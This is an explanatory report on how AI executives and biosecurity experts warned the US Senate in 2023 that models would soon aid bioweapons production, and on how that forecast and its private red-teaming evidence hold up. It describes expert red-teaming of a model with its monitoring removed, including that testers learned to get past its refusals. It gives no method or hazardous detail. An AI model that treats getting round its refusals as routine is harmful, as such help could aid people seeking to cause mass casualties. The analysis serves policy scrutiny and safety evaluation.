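# Warnings to policymakers about AI and biological weapons based on private evidence, 2023–2025, and how the forecasts fared

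## What do uplift, red-teaming and congressional testimony mean here?

Between 2023 and 2025, leaders of AI companies and specialists in biosecurity (the effort to prevent the deliberate misuse of dangerous organisms) warned legislators and officials that AI models would soon help people make biological weapons. Several relied on private evidence, describing what their tests had found without publishing enough detail for anyone else to check. The best-known example is the testimony of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. On 25 July 2023 he told a United States Senate subcommittee that models expected in two to three years posed a substantial risk of filling in all the missing pieces of bioweapons production. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), on the news site Tech Policy Press, is a lightly edited text of the hearing.

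The forecast's two to three years ended in July 2026, so we can now compare it with what happened. That requires defining a few terms that people in this debate often use loosely, and understanding what a senator can and cannot learn from a witness.

### Language models and biology in mid-2023

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a huge body of text and writes answers to whatever a user types. Claude 2, which Anthropic launched on 11 July 2023, gives a rough idea of what the better models could do at the time. SiliconANGLE (2023) described it as a tool for analysis, summarising long documents and helping with programming, and relayed Anthropic's warning that it might still make things up. TechNewsWorld reported that Claude 2 scored 76.5% on the multiple-choice section of a bar exam. On the GRE, the American entrance test for graduate school, it scored above the 90th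 percentile in reading and writing but only matched the median applicant in mathematics. On a programming test it scored 71.2%, compared with 56.0% for earlier models.

Biology stood out among the possible dangers because expertise is one of the main barriers to an attack. Governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that biology has no equivalent choke point, because the equipment is common and people with modest resources can get it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) adds that weapons work and ordinary research often use the same materials and technology, which makes misuse hard to spot. Amodei told the senators that some steps in bioweapons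 production need knowledge "that can't be found on Google or in textbooks", and that this helps keep people safe. If he was right, a readily available source of expert advice is a security problem, even though the same advice would be very useful to a medical researcher.

That argument is ambiguous because knowledge can be missing from textbooks for two reasons. Some is missing only because few people have written it down, and a model that has picked it up, or can work it out, could type it out for a user. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. A recipe can tell a cook to knead dough until it is elastic, but the cook learns what "elastic" feels like by practising. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) lists among the tacit skills needed in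 a biology laboratory manual dexterity, operating specialised equipment, keeping samples free of contamination and carrying out a long procedure over several days.

Sources disagree about how far a model can replace this kind of practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, reports that models provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, such as by helping users work out why an experiment failed. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that the main obstacle for an untrained person is often skill, not knowledge. Amodei's phrase covers both skill and knowledge, and the forecast is much easier to fulfil if it refers only to what a model can put into words.

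### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with only other resources, such as the internet. Researchers can't observe the same person attempting a new task both with and without the model, so they compare groups. Suppose a researcher randomly splits 100 people with no laboratory background into two groups of 50 and gives everyone the same task, the same amount of time and access to the internet. One group also gets an AI model. If 10 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 succeed with the model, the success rates are 20% and 30%, so the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

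Both numbers are useful because a rise from 2% to 3% is also a factor of 1.5, but it means one extra success per hundred people instead of ten.

The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, as its baseline. Most experiments use today's internet without AI, which is now hard to arrange. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had to steer their comparison group away from the AI summaries in Google's search results, and Hong and colleagues blocked language models on both the laptops and the network. An experiment that let the comparison group use AI-written search results would measure less uplift, even though the actual risk would be no lower.

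The choice of task also affects what a study can show. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that if nearly everyone in the comparison group succeeds, a model has no room to help. If hardly anyone in either group succeeds, a small study will struggle to tell the groups apart. The task is almost never actual weapons work, since that could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers often substitute similar but harmless procedures. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the notion of uplift "not well defined" until a study specifies the attacker and the attacker's motives and resources.

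Much of the confusion in public discussion comes from treating three different findings as one.

The easiest finding to obtain is that a model gives correct answers. Researchers give the model a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and compare its score with that of human experts. Zhang and colleagues explain that because no user is involved, the score can understate or overstate how much the model would help someone. A person can question several models for hours and get further than any single answer would take them. A person can also use the models badly, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them.

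In a planning study, people write plans or answer questions with or without a model, and researchers score the results. This measures uplift, but only in producing a document.

A wet-lab trial has people carry out physical laboratory work. Romero-Severson and colleagues reserve the term "real uplift" for this, and they describe a large gap between designing something with a model's help and making it, especially for people without expertise. Such trials are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks and 153 participants. Succeeding in one is still far from producing a weapon, since an attacker would also have to obtain equipment and regulated materials. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing uplift figures across these kinds of study, and would like researchers to report information-gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from mistakes separately.

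### Expert red-teaming

Most of the 2023 warnings did not come from two-group experiments. Anthropic's came from expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, usually without a comparison group. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), defines red-teaming more generally as simulating attacks or misuse to learn how to prevent them.

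Anthropic described its method the day after the hearing, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Company staff and outside biosecurity experts first decided what information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate it would need to be. The experts then spent more than 150 hours, in long sessions, testing a version of the model without the public product's monitoring. They learned how to get past its refusals and judged its answers.

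Red-teaming is a good way to find out what a model can produce when pushed by someone who knows the subject. An expert can tell when an answer contains something hard to find elsewhere and when it is nonsense. The results show less about what a beginner could do, since a beginner might not know what to ask and might not spot wrong answers. Red-teaming alone also cannot quantify uplift, because it has no second group working from a search engine for comparison. Anthropic listed that comparison among the experiments it still wanted to run.

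The choice of specialists matters too. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, recalled Amodei telling him about another company that had used graduate students for the same job. Amodei declined to criticise anyone but said that a test can look reliable and later turn out to have been unreliable.

### Novices and experts

In these studies, a novice is a person with little or no experience of laboratory biology, but the exact definition varies. Zhang and colleagues recruited people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy alongside science and engineering students. Half of the participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues came from biological fields, although few had much practical experience. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which would exclude many of the participants with philosophy backgrounds in the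 study by Zhang and colleagues.

OpenAI sets separate capability thresholds (levels of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards) for helping novices and helping experts. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating threats that already exist. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Helping novices is a concern mainly because far more people would be able to attempt an attack, while helping experts could make the worst attack more severe.

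The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as unsettled whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the replies. They expect specialists to gain speed and help with troubleshooting more than any fundamentally new ability. States may gain least in relative terms because they already have the skills, though a small improvement could matter more in a well-equipped programme. Amodei was concerned in 2023 that AI could let "a much larger set of actors" misuse biology, so evidence about people with little training bears on his forecast more directly than evidence about experts.

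### How officials heard the claims

A warning can reach a legislator in several ways, and they differ a great deal in what the public gets to see afterwards.

Written testimony is the fullest form of testimony, and the witness decides what goes into it. Senate witnesses generally have to file it at least a day before they speak, and committees seldom limit its length, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a Congressional Research Service guide to how witnesses testify. Most committees post it online soon after the hearing, according to the U.S. Senate's website.

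Spoken testimony is usually a short summary of the written version, so qualifications can be lost. Most committees rarely ask for an oath at hearings on legislation, but Blumenthal had all three witnesses swear one on 25 July 2023. An oath makes lying riskier, since perjury before Congress is a crime. But it does little to test a forecast, because a witness who sincerely believes a prediction is telling the truth even if the prediction later proves wrong.

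Witnesses can reveal more when senators question them than in their prepared statements. Many committees allow each senator about five minutes per witness in the first round, and senators often send further questions in writing. Amodei gave his most specific dates, 2025 and 2026 with some chance of 2024, when Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses what Congress should do. Blumenthal then kept the record open for two weeks for written questions. The committee must put a transcript or recording of a public hearing online within 21 business days, and it usually also publishes a printed record, which may include the written answers. Unofficial transcripts appear sooner but can contain errors. The one Hendrix published renders the name of Amodei's company, Anthropic, as "philanthropic", and includes a note advising readers to check quotations against the video.

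Private meetings leave a much smaller public record. A Senate committee can vote to close a hearing for reasons specified in Senate rules (Congressional Research Service, 2004). It must still keep a transcript or recording unless a majority votes not to, but it does not have to post one. These rules do not cover a company's private briefing for officials, because that is not a committee meeting. Amodei told the subcommittee that Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials and that all of them "found the results disquieting". He did not name the officials, and the public has only his account of their reaction. Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, also mentioned a conversation with Amodei about how Anthropic had tested its model for biological dangers, so he had heard something about the tests outside the hearing.

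The Senate's AI Insight Forums fell somewhere in between. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, set up this invitation-only series in 2023 because he thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for the subject. Axios (2023) described the forums as closed-door sessions. The four senators who hosted them, known as the Senate AI Working Group, held nine forums and counted more than 150 participating experts. The eighth, on 6 December 2023, covered "doomsday scenarios", including nuclear and biological weapons. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, lists seventeen guests, including Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI and Rocco Casagrande of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Schumer's office published the guests' written statements online as *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Miller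 had to rely on summaries from Schumer's office and on what participants were willing to tell a reporter for an account of the discussion. Readers can therefore see what guests submitted, but not how well their claims held up to objections in the room.

None of these channels requires a witness to hand over data by default. A committee can request documents and, if the witness refuses, issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce them. The rules and statutes that the U.S. Senate compiles for its committees include criminal and civil ways to enforce one. Without a subpoena, a witness can describe a study in a sentence, decline to publish it on security grounds, and still comply fully with the rules for testimony.

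### July 2023

On Friday 21 July, four days before the hearing, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, internal and external red-teaming of their models for national security dangers, explicitly including biological risks. The companies had therefore accepted in principle that they should test for this danger, but had not agreed on how to test or who else would see the results. Blumenthal opened the hearing by praising the commitments, then called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Amodei was the first of three witnesses to speak, ahead of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In his opening statement he mentioned the launch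 of Claude 2 two weeks earlier. The misuse of biology was the only danger he described in any detail, before he turned to what he wanted the government to do.

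## What did Anthropic's chief executive forecast to the Senate in July 2023?

Amodei put the forecast in writing, summarised it aloud, and returned to it several times under questioning. He was consistent about the time frame of two to three years, but much less consistent about the rest. Some versions make the danger sound more likely than others, and only some say that the forecast applies if appropriate safeguards are not in place.

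### The written and spoken versions

Amodei (2023), *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gives the most careful version of the forecast. It places biology among the medium-term dangers of AI, two to three years off. Anthropic had studied whether AI could fill in the harder steps in producing a biological weapon, and found that the systems of the time could fill in some of them, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI could by then supply "all the missing pieces", unless developers and governments had adopted "appropriate guardrails and mitigations". He warned that this ability "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale attack.

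The best source for what Amodei said aloud is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official printed record. Hendrix's transcript has the same forecast sentence, but a misplaced full stop shortly before it makes Amodei seem worried that people had been misusing biology "over the last six months". The phrase actually referred to how long Anthropic's study had taken.

In his opening statement, Amodei dropped the condition, the "could" and the phrase about technical capability. The sentence about the missing pieces now ended with "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He may have made these changes only to cut six pages down to a few minutes. He then immediately mentioned the mitigations in Anthropic's own models, so he wasn't describing the danger as unavoidable. Still, The Washington Times (2023) paraphrased the forecast the same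 day without the condition, which fairly represents what he said at the hearing.

His answers to questions varied more. He told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Most people would take "likely" to mean a better than even chance, whereas a risk can be substantial at 10% or 20%. But he was referring back to his testimony in an answer about measuring risks, and he may not have meant to raise the odds. Later he applied the two to three years to "the frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. He called the risks of the open models released by then (which anyone can download and run) "relatively limited", though he was very concerned about where they were heading. On that reading, the forecast could come true even if no open model reached the dangerous level in time.

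Amodei gave specific years in reply to Hawley, saying that he "would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". "Target" could mean when the danger would arrive or when Congress should have rules ready, but "some chance of 2024" makes more sense as a date for the danger. In his next sentence he loosely restated the guardrail condition, warning of "a really bad time" if nothing was in place to restrain what people could do with AI systems.

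### How Anthropic restated it

In a post the next day, Anthropic included the condition ("if unmitigated") and gave a more precise timeframe, writing that the risks might become real in two to three years, "rather than five or more". Anthropic also thought that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". This claim about uplift is easier to meet than the one in the testimony, because a model could help a great deal without supplying every missing piece.

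Amodei gave a probability only after the hearing, in an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's interview podcast released on 8 August 2023. Patel asked him to explain his testimony, and Amodei said that people had misunderstood it. His concern was that models would supply missing pieces that were scattered across many textbooks or absent from all of them, rather than repeat alarming facts that anyone could find on Google. These pieces included the implicit know-how for working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. Asked about the chance that models could supply them in two or three years, he said, "I wouldn't say it's 100%. It could be 50-50."

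Later restatements were vaguer. In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* recalled a warning that frontier models "might pose real risks" within two to three years, in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse together. A forecast of "real risks" is much easier to satisfy than one of "all the missing pieces". The company thought the world was by then "substantially closer" to such risks, although the uplift over existing tools was still relatively small. In June 2026, near the end of the period he had named, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" the cybersecurity risks that had already appeared. He added that in 2023 and 2024 it had been unclear exactly what form the dangers would take and how best to test for them.

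### What the forecast covers

The two to three years in Amodei's written testimony, counted from the hearing, run from July 2025 to July 2026. His answer to Hawley gives a slightly wider window, from January 2025 to the end of 2026, with a small chance of something earlier. A model that appeared in the autumn of 2026 would fall only within the wider window. The written testimony is the better one to hold Amodei to, since he had time to choose the words.

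He also didn't specify whether the models had to be available to the public. If a company had a model that could fill in every missing piece but let only a few vetted customers use it, his prediction about ability would be correct, even though hardly anyone would have access to the model.

More importantly, the testimony predicted an ability, not an attack. An attack also needs somebody who wants to carry it out and can get the materials and equipment. If nobody had used an AI-assisted weapon in an attack by July 2026, that would be weak evidence about what the models could do, because such attacks might be rare even if they had become easier. An attack by trained specialists who used a chatbot only for minor paperwork wouldn't vindicate the forecast. The spoken version comes closer to predicting attacks. Patel came closer still when he described the models in his question as two to three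 years from "potentially enabling" large-scale bioterrorism, though an attack could be possible without happening.

The written forecast contains four claims that we can judge separately.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models in 2023 filled in some of the difficult steps, incompletely and unreliably | Outside experts test models from that time and get some correct answers that they cannot find in textbooks or through a search engine | The correct answers turn out to be easy to find, or the models get none of the difficult steps right |
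| Models two to three years later can fill in all the missing pieces | Specialists list the missing steps beforehand, and a model gives correct and dependable help with every one | The best models still fail at an essential step |
| This could greatly widen the range of people able to mount a large attack | In wet-lab trials, people with little training do far better with a model on harmless work of similar difficulty | Large enough trials of capable models find little difference, because people still lack practical skill |
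| The danger arises if guardrails are absent | Models give the help when testers switch the safeguards off, and withhold it when the safeguards are on | Models cannot give the help even with the safeguards off |

The claim about 2023 is a finding rather than a prediction, and it was the only claim Anthropic could have proved at the time. The other claims extrapolate from it, so if the models of 2023 had been doing no better than a search engine, there would have been no trend to extend.

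Read literally, "all the missing pieces" makes the claim false if there is even one essential step that models can't help with. But Anthropic never published its list of steps, so outsiders have to test models on substitutes, and a model can do very well on those while failing at something on the real list. The reverse can also happen if the substitutes are harder. Amodei clarified the phrase a little in his explanation to Patel, where he counted troubleshooting among the missing pieces, so a model that only recited procedures wouldn't meet the forecast. Nothing he said implies that a model must also give its user manual skill.

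The claim about who could mount an attack needs evidence of its own, because models might supply every piece of written knowledge and still leave the number of capable attackers almost unchanged if the main obstacle is tacit knowledge or getting hold of materials. They might also widen the range of attackers without supplying everything, by helping people who already have most of the training. Amodei did not estimate how many people had the technical capability in 2023, or how many more would count as "greatly" widening the range. The word "could" also weakens the claim, so a trial in which models helped little would be evidence against a large effect but would not strictly contradict him.

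### The guardrail condition

The condition is reasonable, since a warning shouldn't count as a failure if people heed it and their precautions work. But it also makes the forecast hard to disprove. If nothing bad happens, Amodei can credit the guardrails, and if something does, he can reply that they weren't "appropriate". Testing models without their safeguards avoids this problem, because it shows whether the ability exists regardless of how well the safeguards work.

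It isn't clear whose guardrails he meant. In the same testimony, Amodei described Anthropic's own measures, such as training its models to be less likely to answer harmful requests and building systems to catch users who broke the rules. He then argued that these would not be enough, because bad actors could steal a model, build one, or adapt an open one that was powerful enough. He was also asking Congress for a system of mandatory tests, so "appropriate guardrails" is most naturally read as guardrails that cover every developer with a sufficiently capable model.

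In the written sentence, what AI systems "will be able to" do depends on guardrails. Yet Amodei told Patel that when developers train a model to behave well, the worrying knowledge and abilities "don't disappear" and the model merely learns not to output them. If so, guardrails of this kind change what a user can get out of a model but not its underlying ability. The forecast is best read as a claim that models would acquire the ability with or without guardrails, and that guardrails would determine how many people could use it.

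### Why one outcome can't refute a "substantial risk"

A dry day doesn't show that a weather forecaster was wrong to give a 30% chance of rain, but even a single result is some evidence about a forecast's accuracy, and we can calculate how much.

Suppose that one forecaster gives a 60% chance that some model will be able to supply all the missing pieces by July 2026, and another gives 10%. A senator begins by trusting them equally, so the odds between them are 1 to 1. If the event happens, the senator compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave it:

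60% ÷ 10% = 6

The odds are now 6 to 1 in favour of the more worried forecaster. If the event doesn't happen, the senator compares the probabilities that they gave to its not happening, which are 40% and 90%:

90% ÷ 40% = 2.25

The odds are now 9 to 4 in favour of the sceptic. If the senator starts at 50%, their confidence that the worried forecaster has the better judgement would rise to about 86% in the first case and fall only to about 31% in the second, where the forecast fails. After three such failures on unrelated questions, the odds would be about 11 to 1 for the sceptic, and the senator would have good reason to stop listening to the worried forecaster.

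If we replace the 60% with the "50-50" that Amodei offered Patel, the figures become 5 to 1 in his favour if the event happens and 9 to 5 in the sceptic's favour if it doesn't. But he didn't give the Senate a number, and many people would call a 10% risk substantial when the possible harm is a large biological attack. If he meant 10%, he and the sceptic in this example were making the same forecast, and no outcome could favour one over the other.

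A yes-or-no verdict also loses information. A model that reliably handled nine of ten missing steps would count as a miss, just like a model that handled none, but anyone deciding how seriously to take the next warning should treat those results very differently.

### Where two to three years came from

Most of the argument for the date in Amodei's written testimony was about AI in general. He wrote that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency roughly doubled every year. He called the combined rate "staggering" but didn't calculate it. Multiplying his figures gives growth of about 6 to 20 times a year.

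| Growth since July 2023 | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 4 to 25 times | 8 to 125 times |
| Speed of chips | 2 to 4 times | 2.8 to 8 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 4 times | 8 times |
| All three multiplied | 32 to 400 times | about 180 to 8,000 times |

Even taken at face value, this forecast is very loose. Under the growth rates and period that Amodei gave, the highest figure is 250 times the lowest.

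The larger problem is that the product measures what goes into training, and a model with 400 times the input isn't necessarily 400 times better at anything. Amodei told Patel that practical performance was going up "relatively linearly", even as the resources behind it multiplied, and that it was always unpredictable. Suppose every tenfold increase in input produces one equal step of improvement. Then 32 times the input produces about one and a half steps, and 8,000 times produces just under four. To estimate a date for biology from this, we would need to know how many steps separated the 2023 models from one that could fill in all the missing pieces, and the testimony doesn't include that number.

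Amodei did have reasons specific to biology, which he gave more fully in the interview. He thought the subject suited language models because progress in it depends on knowing and connecting many facts, and models had already learned a lot of them. He also said that Anthropic had compared the best models with earlier ones and that the trend showed "every sign" of a real problem in two or three years. When Patel suggested that a model might go from getting something right one time in 100 to one time in ten, Amodei agreed and said he had seen other abilities, such as arithmetic, emerge this way. This argument is better than the one about chips because it concerns the ability in question. But nobody outside Anthropic could check it without the scores, and a trend across a few models is weak evidence for predicting a date.

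Amodei also used the same two to three years elsewhere, which is a little suspicious. He applied it to the whole medium-term category of risks, and he urged the senators to make policy for the technology as it would be in two to three years. He gave Patel the same figure for a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. He may have based the biological date as much on his view of overall AI progress as on the biology results.

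Timing is even harder to predict because many steps must be combined. Anthropic noted that causing harm often requires someone to combine many pieces of accurate information. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it completes all ten steps about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% accuracy per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A model could therefore seem almost useless for the whole task until shortly before it became dependable. The result also depends on the user. Someone knowledgeable who catches mistakes could succeed with a much worse model, while a beginner might fail even with a nearly perfect one by mishandling a step it had explained correctly.

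## What was the undisclosed evidence behind that forecast?

Anthropic did not publish the study that Amodei summarised for the Senate, but most of its method can be reconstructed from details released over the next few months. In a post the day after the hearing, Anthropic described six months of work, including more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) later named Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, as the firm Anthropic had hired for those 150 hours. Anthropic declined to tell Semafor anything more about the findings. A few weeks later, when the Senate held its closed forum on doomsday scenarios in December, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023) gave far more detail about the testing.

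These accounts may not describe the same work. Gryphon had been working with several AI developers since February 2023, and Casagrande reported most of his results for leading language models without naming them. But he did say that Gryphon wrote the central set of questions for Anthropic, and Anthropic's six months began at about the same time as Gryphon's work. In August, Amodei also told Patel about a comparison with earlier models that sounds like one of Casagrande's tests. Still, some of the work Casagrande described may date from after the hearing.

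### How the experts tested the model

The experts tested a model similar to Claude 2, according to the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which ties the company's safeguards to capability thresholds. They used a private interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, so their tests suited a forecast with a condition about guardrails.

Gryphon's staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. They wrote a rubric of several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge, covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times, because a language model's answers are partly random and can be right one time and wrong the next.

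Ten attempts are enough to separate questions that a model nearly always gets right from those it nearly always gets wrong, but they give only a rough estimate of accuracy in between. If a model is right five times out of ten, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A model that answers correctly one time in twenty will fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, and a tester could easily conclude that it doesn't know the answer.

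### What the experts found

Casagrande reported that the models answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and some of the critical ones nearly always, but also made frequent mistakes and invented answers. A team member who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus judged that the models could troubleshoot common problems in that work at a postdoctoral level. This result is especially relevant to the forecast because Amodei counted troubleshooting among the missing pieces. Casagrande thought the models could help experienced scientists with subjects outside their training and people with less training with more basic matters. He wrote that he was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models were.

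Anthropic was more restrained and wrote in its July post that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level, but did so infrequently in most of the areas studied. Amodei told Patel that the models mostly could not yet supply the key missing pieces. Even when they could, they sometimes made things up, which he called "the thing that's keeping us safe".

In its September policy, Anthropic described two types of dangerous information that models of this kind could give. The first was no more useful than what a search engine would find. The second was hard to find elsewhere, but the models gave it too inconsistently to raise the risk of harm much. Anthropic judged that Claude 2 gave the first type and sometimes the second. A shorter summary of the policy called such information "not yet useful".

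Casagrande's and Amodei's accounts are compatible, though they leave different impressions. A model that answers almost any given question correctly three times in ten can answer almost everything "at least sometimes", as Casagrande put it, and still fill in the steps "incompletely and unreliably", as Amodei told the Senate.

A harder problem is that Casagrande didn't report how many of the questions a competent person could have answered with a search engine. Amodei's forecast was about steps that need knowledge missing from Google and textbooks, whereas Gryphon's rubric covered the whole process. A high score would tell us little about those steps if most of the questions were easy to look up, and even a low score would be worrying if nearly all were hard. Casagrande's phrase "critical knowledge gaps" suggests that they were hard, but outsiders have no other evidence of their difficulty.

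### How earlier models supported a forecast about later ones

A test of one model in 2023 can't tell us what models will do in 2025 or 2026. For that, Anthropic needed a trend.

Gryphon worked with the developers to test versions of the models that simulated the performance of models available several months or a year earlier. It used more than a dozen questions, asked 10,000 times, and these versions were significantly less able to answer them. Anthropic also reported signs that models became more capable in this area as they got larger.

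The large number of repeats makes sense if the older versions were rarely right. If a model gives the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks ten times will see no correct answers about 99% of the time, while one who asks 10,000 times will see about ten. If later versions are right once in 100 attempts and then once in ten, the first tester will probably see nothing until the last version, then perhaps one success, and may think the ability appeared suddenly, while the second will see the success rate rise about tenfold with each version.

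If Gryphon asked each of 13 questions 10,000 times, it would have had 130,000 answers to grade from every version, and experts spending 150 hours on one version would have had about four seconds per answer. The team presumably used software to score them, which works better for short factual answers than for long explanations. Neither Casagrande nor Anthropic reported how often the scores in this test agreed with an expert's judgement. Casagrande also didn't explain how the developers simulated the older models, or how closely the simulations matched models people had actually used.

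The forecast extrapolated from these results. Models could already produce the right answer to almost every question, so their main weakness was inconsistency, and they had become much more consistent within about a year. Developers were going to train larger models with more computing power, so mistakes should become rarer still. Casagrande thought this might happen as soon as the following year, earlier than Amodei's forecast.

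This is good evidence that the models were improving, but much weaker evidence for a date. Suppose a model's accuracy on a hard question rose from 1% to 10% in a year. (These numbers are invented, since the real ones are private.) One forecaster might expect it to gain another nine percentage points every year. Another might expect the odds of a correct answer, which rose from 1:99 to 1:9, to keep growing by the same factor of 11 every year.

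| Assumption | A year ago | Now | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gains nine points a year | 1% | 10% | 19% | 28% | 37% |
| Odds multiply by 11 a year | 1% | 10% | 55% | 93% | 99% |

Both forecasters fit the past data perfectly, but two years out, one expects a model that is usually wrong and the other expects one that is nearly always right. Amodei had some reason to prefer the steeper curve, because he had watched models gain other skills quickly. Gryphon's test seems to have covered at least three points in time, which is better than two, but they spanned only about a year, and Amodei was extending the trend two or three times that far into the future.

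Two months after the hearing, Anthropic said it was "unclear how much scale-up would be required" for a model to present a significant risk of catastrophe, though it thought there was a real risk that the next generation of models would reach that point. If the company didn't know how much scale-up was needed, Amodei's forecast of two to three years must have depended partly on his judgement as well as the test results.

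The trend could also have made the danger look further away than it was. Anthropic expected models to become more capable in biology once they could use tools, and a comparison of past chatbots would probably miss that improvement.

### Why reliability mattered so much

In 2023, Amodei was relying on the models' unreliability to keep people safe, but that protection could disappear quickly if a task needs ten correct answers in a row. Raising the accuracy of each answer from 90% to 95%, a small improvement on a test, increases the chance of getting all ten right from 35% to 60%.

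A model with 10% accuracy today would get all ten answers right about once in ten billion attempts. Two years later, it would succeed about half the time on the steeper of the two invented curves, but only about three times in a million on the shallower one.

All these figures apply to a user who accepts the first answer to each question. The next table shows how much it helps to recognise wrong answers and ask again.

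| Accuracy of each answer | Success if the user accepts the first answer | Success if the user recognises correct answers and asks up to ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 1 in 10 million | 32% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 60% | Almost 100% |

Real users fall somewhere between the last two columns. A novice may discover a mistake only when an experiment fails, and then has to work out which of the ten answers was wrong.

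The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one answer doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. In practice they may be closely related. For example, a model might have a 50% chance of understanding a subject, and get all ten answers right if it does and all ten wrong if it doesn't. Its average accuracy would still be 50%, but it would complete the task half the time instead of about once in 1,000 attempts.

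A model's errors can also be concentrated on one question. A model that always gets nine answers right and the tenth wrong has an average accuracy of 90%, but it never completes a task that requires all ten, however many times it is asked. Casagrande found that models could answer "almost all" of the questions at least sometimes. He didn't say whether the remaining few were essential, which could matter more than the average score.

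The same arithmetic can make safeguards more effective. Anthropic reported that filters on its public model made it harder to collect the several connected pieces of expert information needed to do harm. If a filter blocked a random half of a perfect model's answers, a user would get all ten on the first try only 0.1% of the time. A user who could keep trying would do better, so the benefit also depends on whether the company notices the attempts and cuts off access. Anthropic gave no figures for how well its filters worked.

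### What stayed private, and what Anthropic offered instead

Amodei told the senators that he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail". Neither he nor Casagrande released the questions, the scores, the error rates or the slope of the trend. Anthropic also withheld its standard for how accurate and how frequent a model's harmful answers would have to be for the model to count as dangerous. That standard, and how far below it the model fell, would have been among the most useful facts for outsiders judging the forecast.

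Anthropic said it withheld the details because they were "highly sensitive". That is a convincing reason to withhold the questions, because a list of the things attackers find hardest to learn, marked to show which ones a chatbot can answer, would help an attacker. Scores for each stage of the process could be risky for the same reason. It is harder to see how someone could misuse a single overall score for each version of the model. Casagrande later disclosed roughly how many questions there were and how often Gryphon asked them, so Anthropic could probably have told the Senate at least that much in July.

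Amodei offered a more detailed private briefing to any senator who wanted one. Anthropic had already briefed US officials and people at private research institutes. It was also testing a process for AI companies to tell each other about such risks and ways to reduce them. In Hendrix's transcript, Amodei says this process was meant less to inform the public than to make other companies aware of the risks.

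Anthropic continued this approach in its September policy, writing that it was not yet publishing its first work on evaluating misuse risks, a more systematic version of the earlier biology study. It said it would share what was useful and safe with "relevant parties", such as others facing similar decisions about releasing a model. But it committed more generally to publishing evaluation results after releasing models, where possible.

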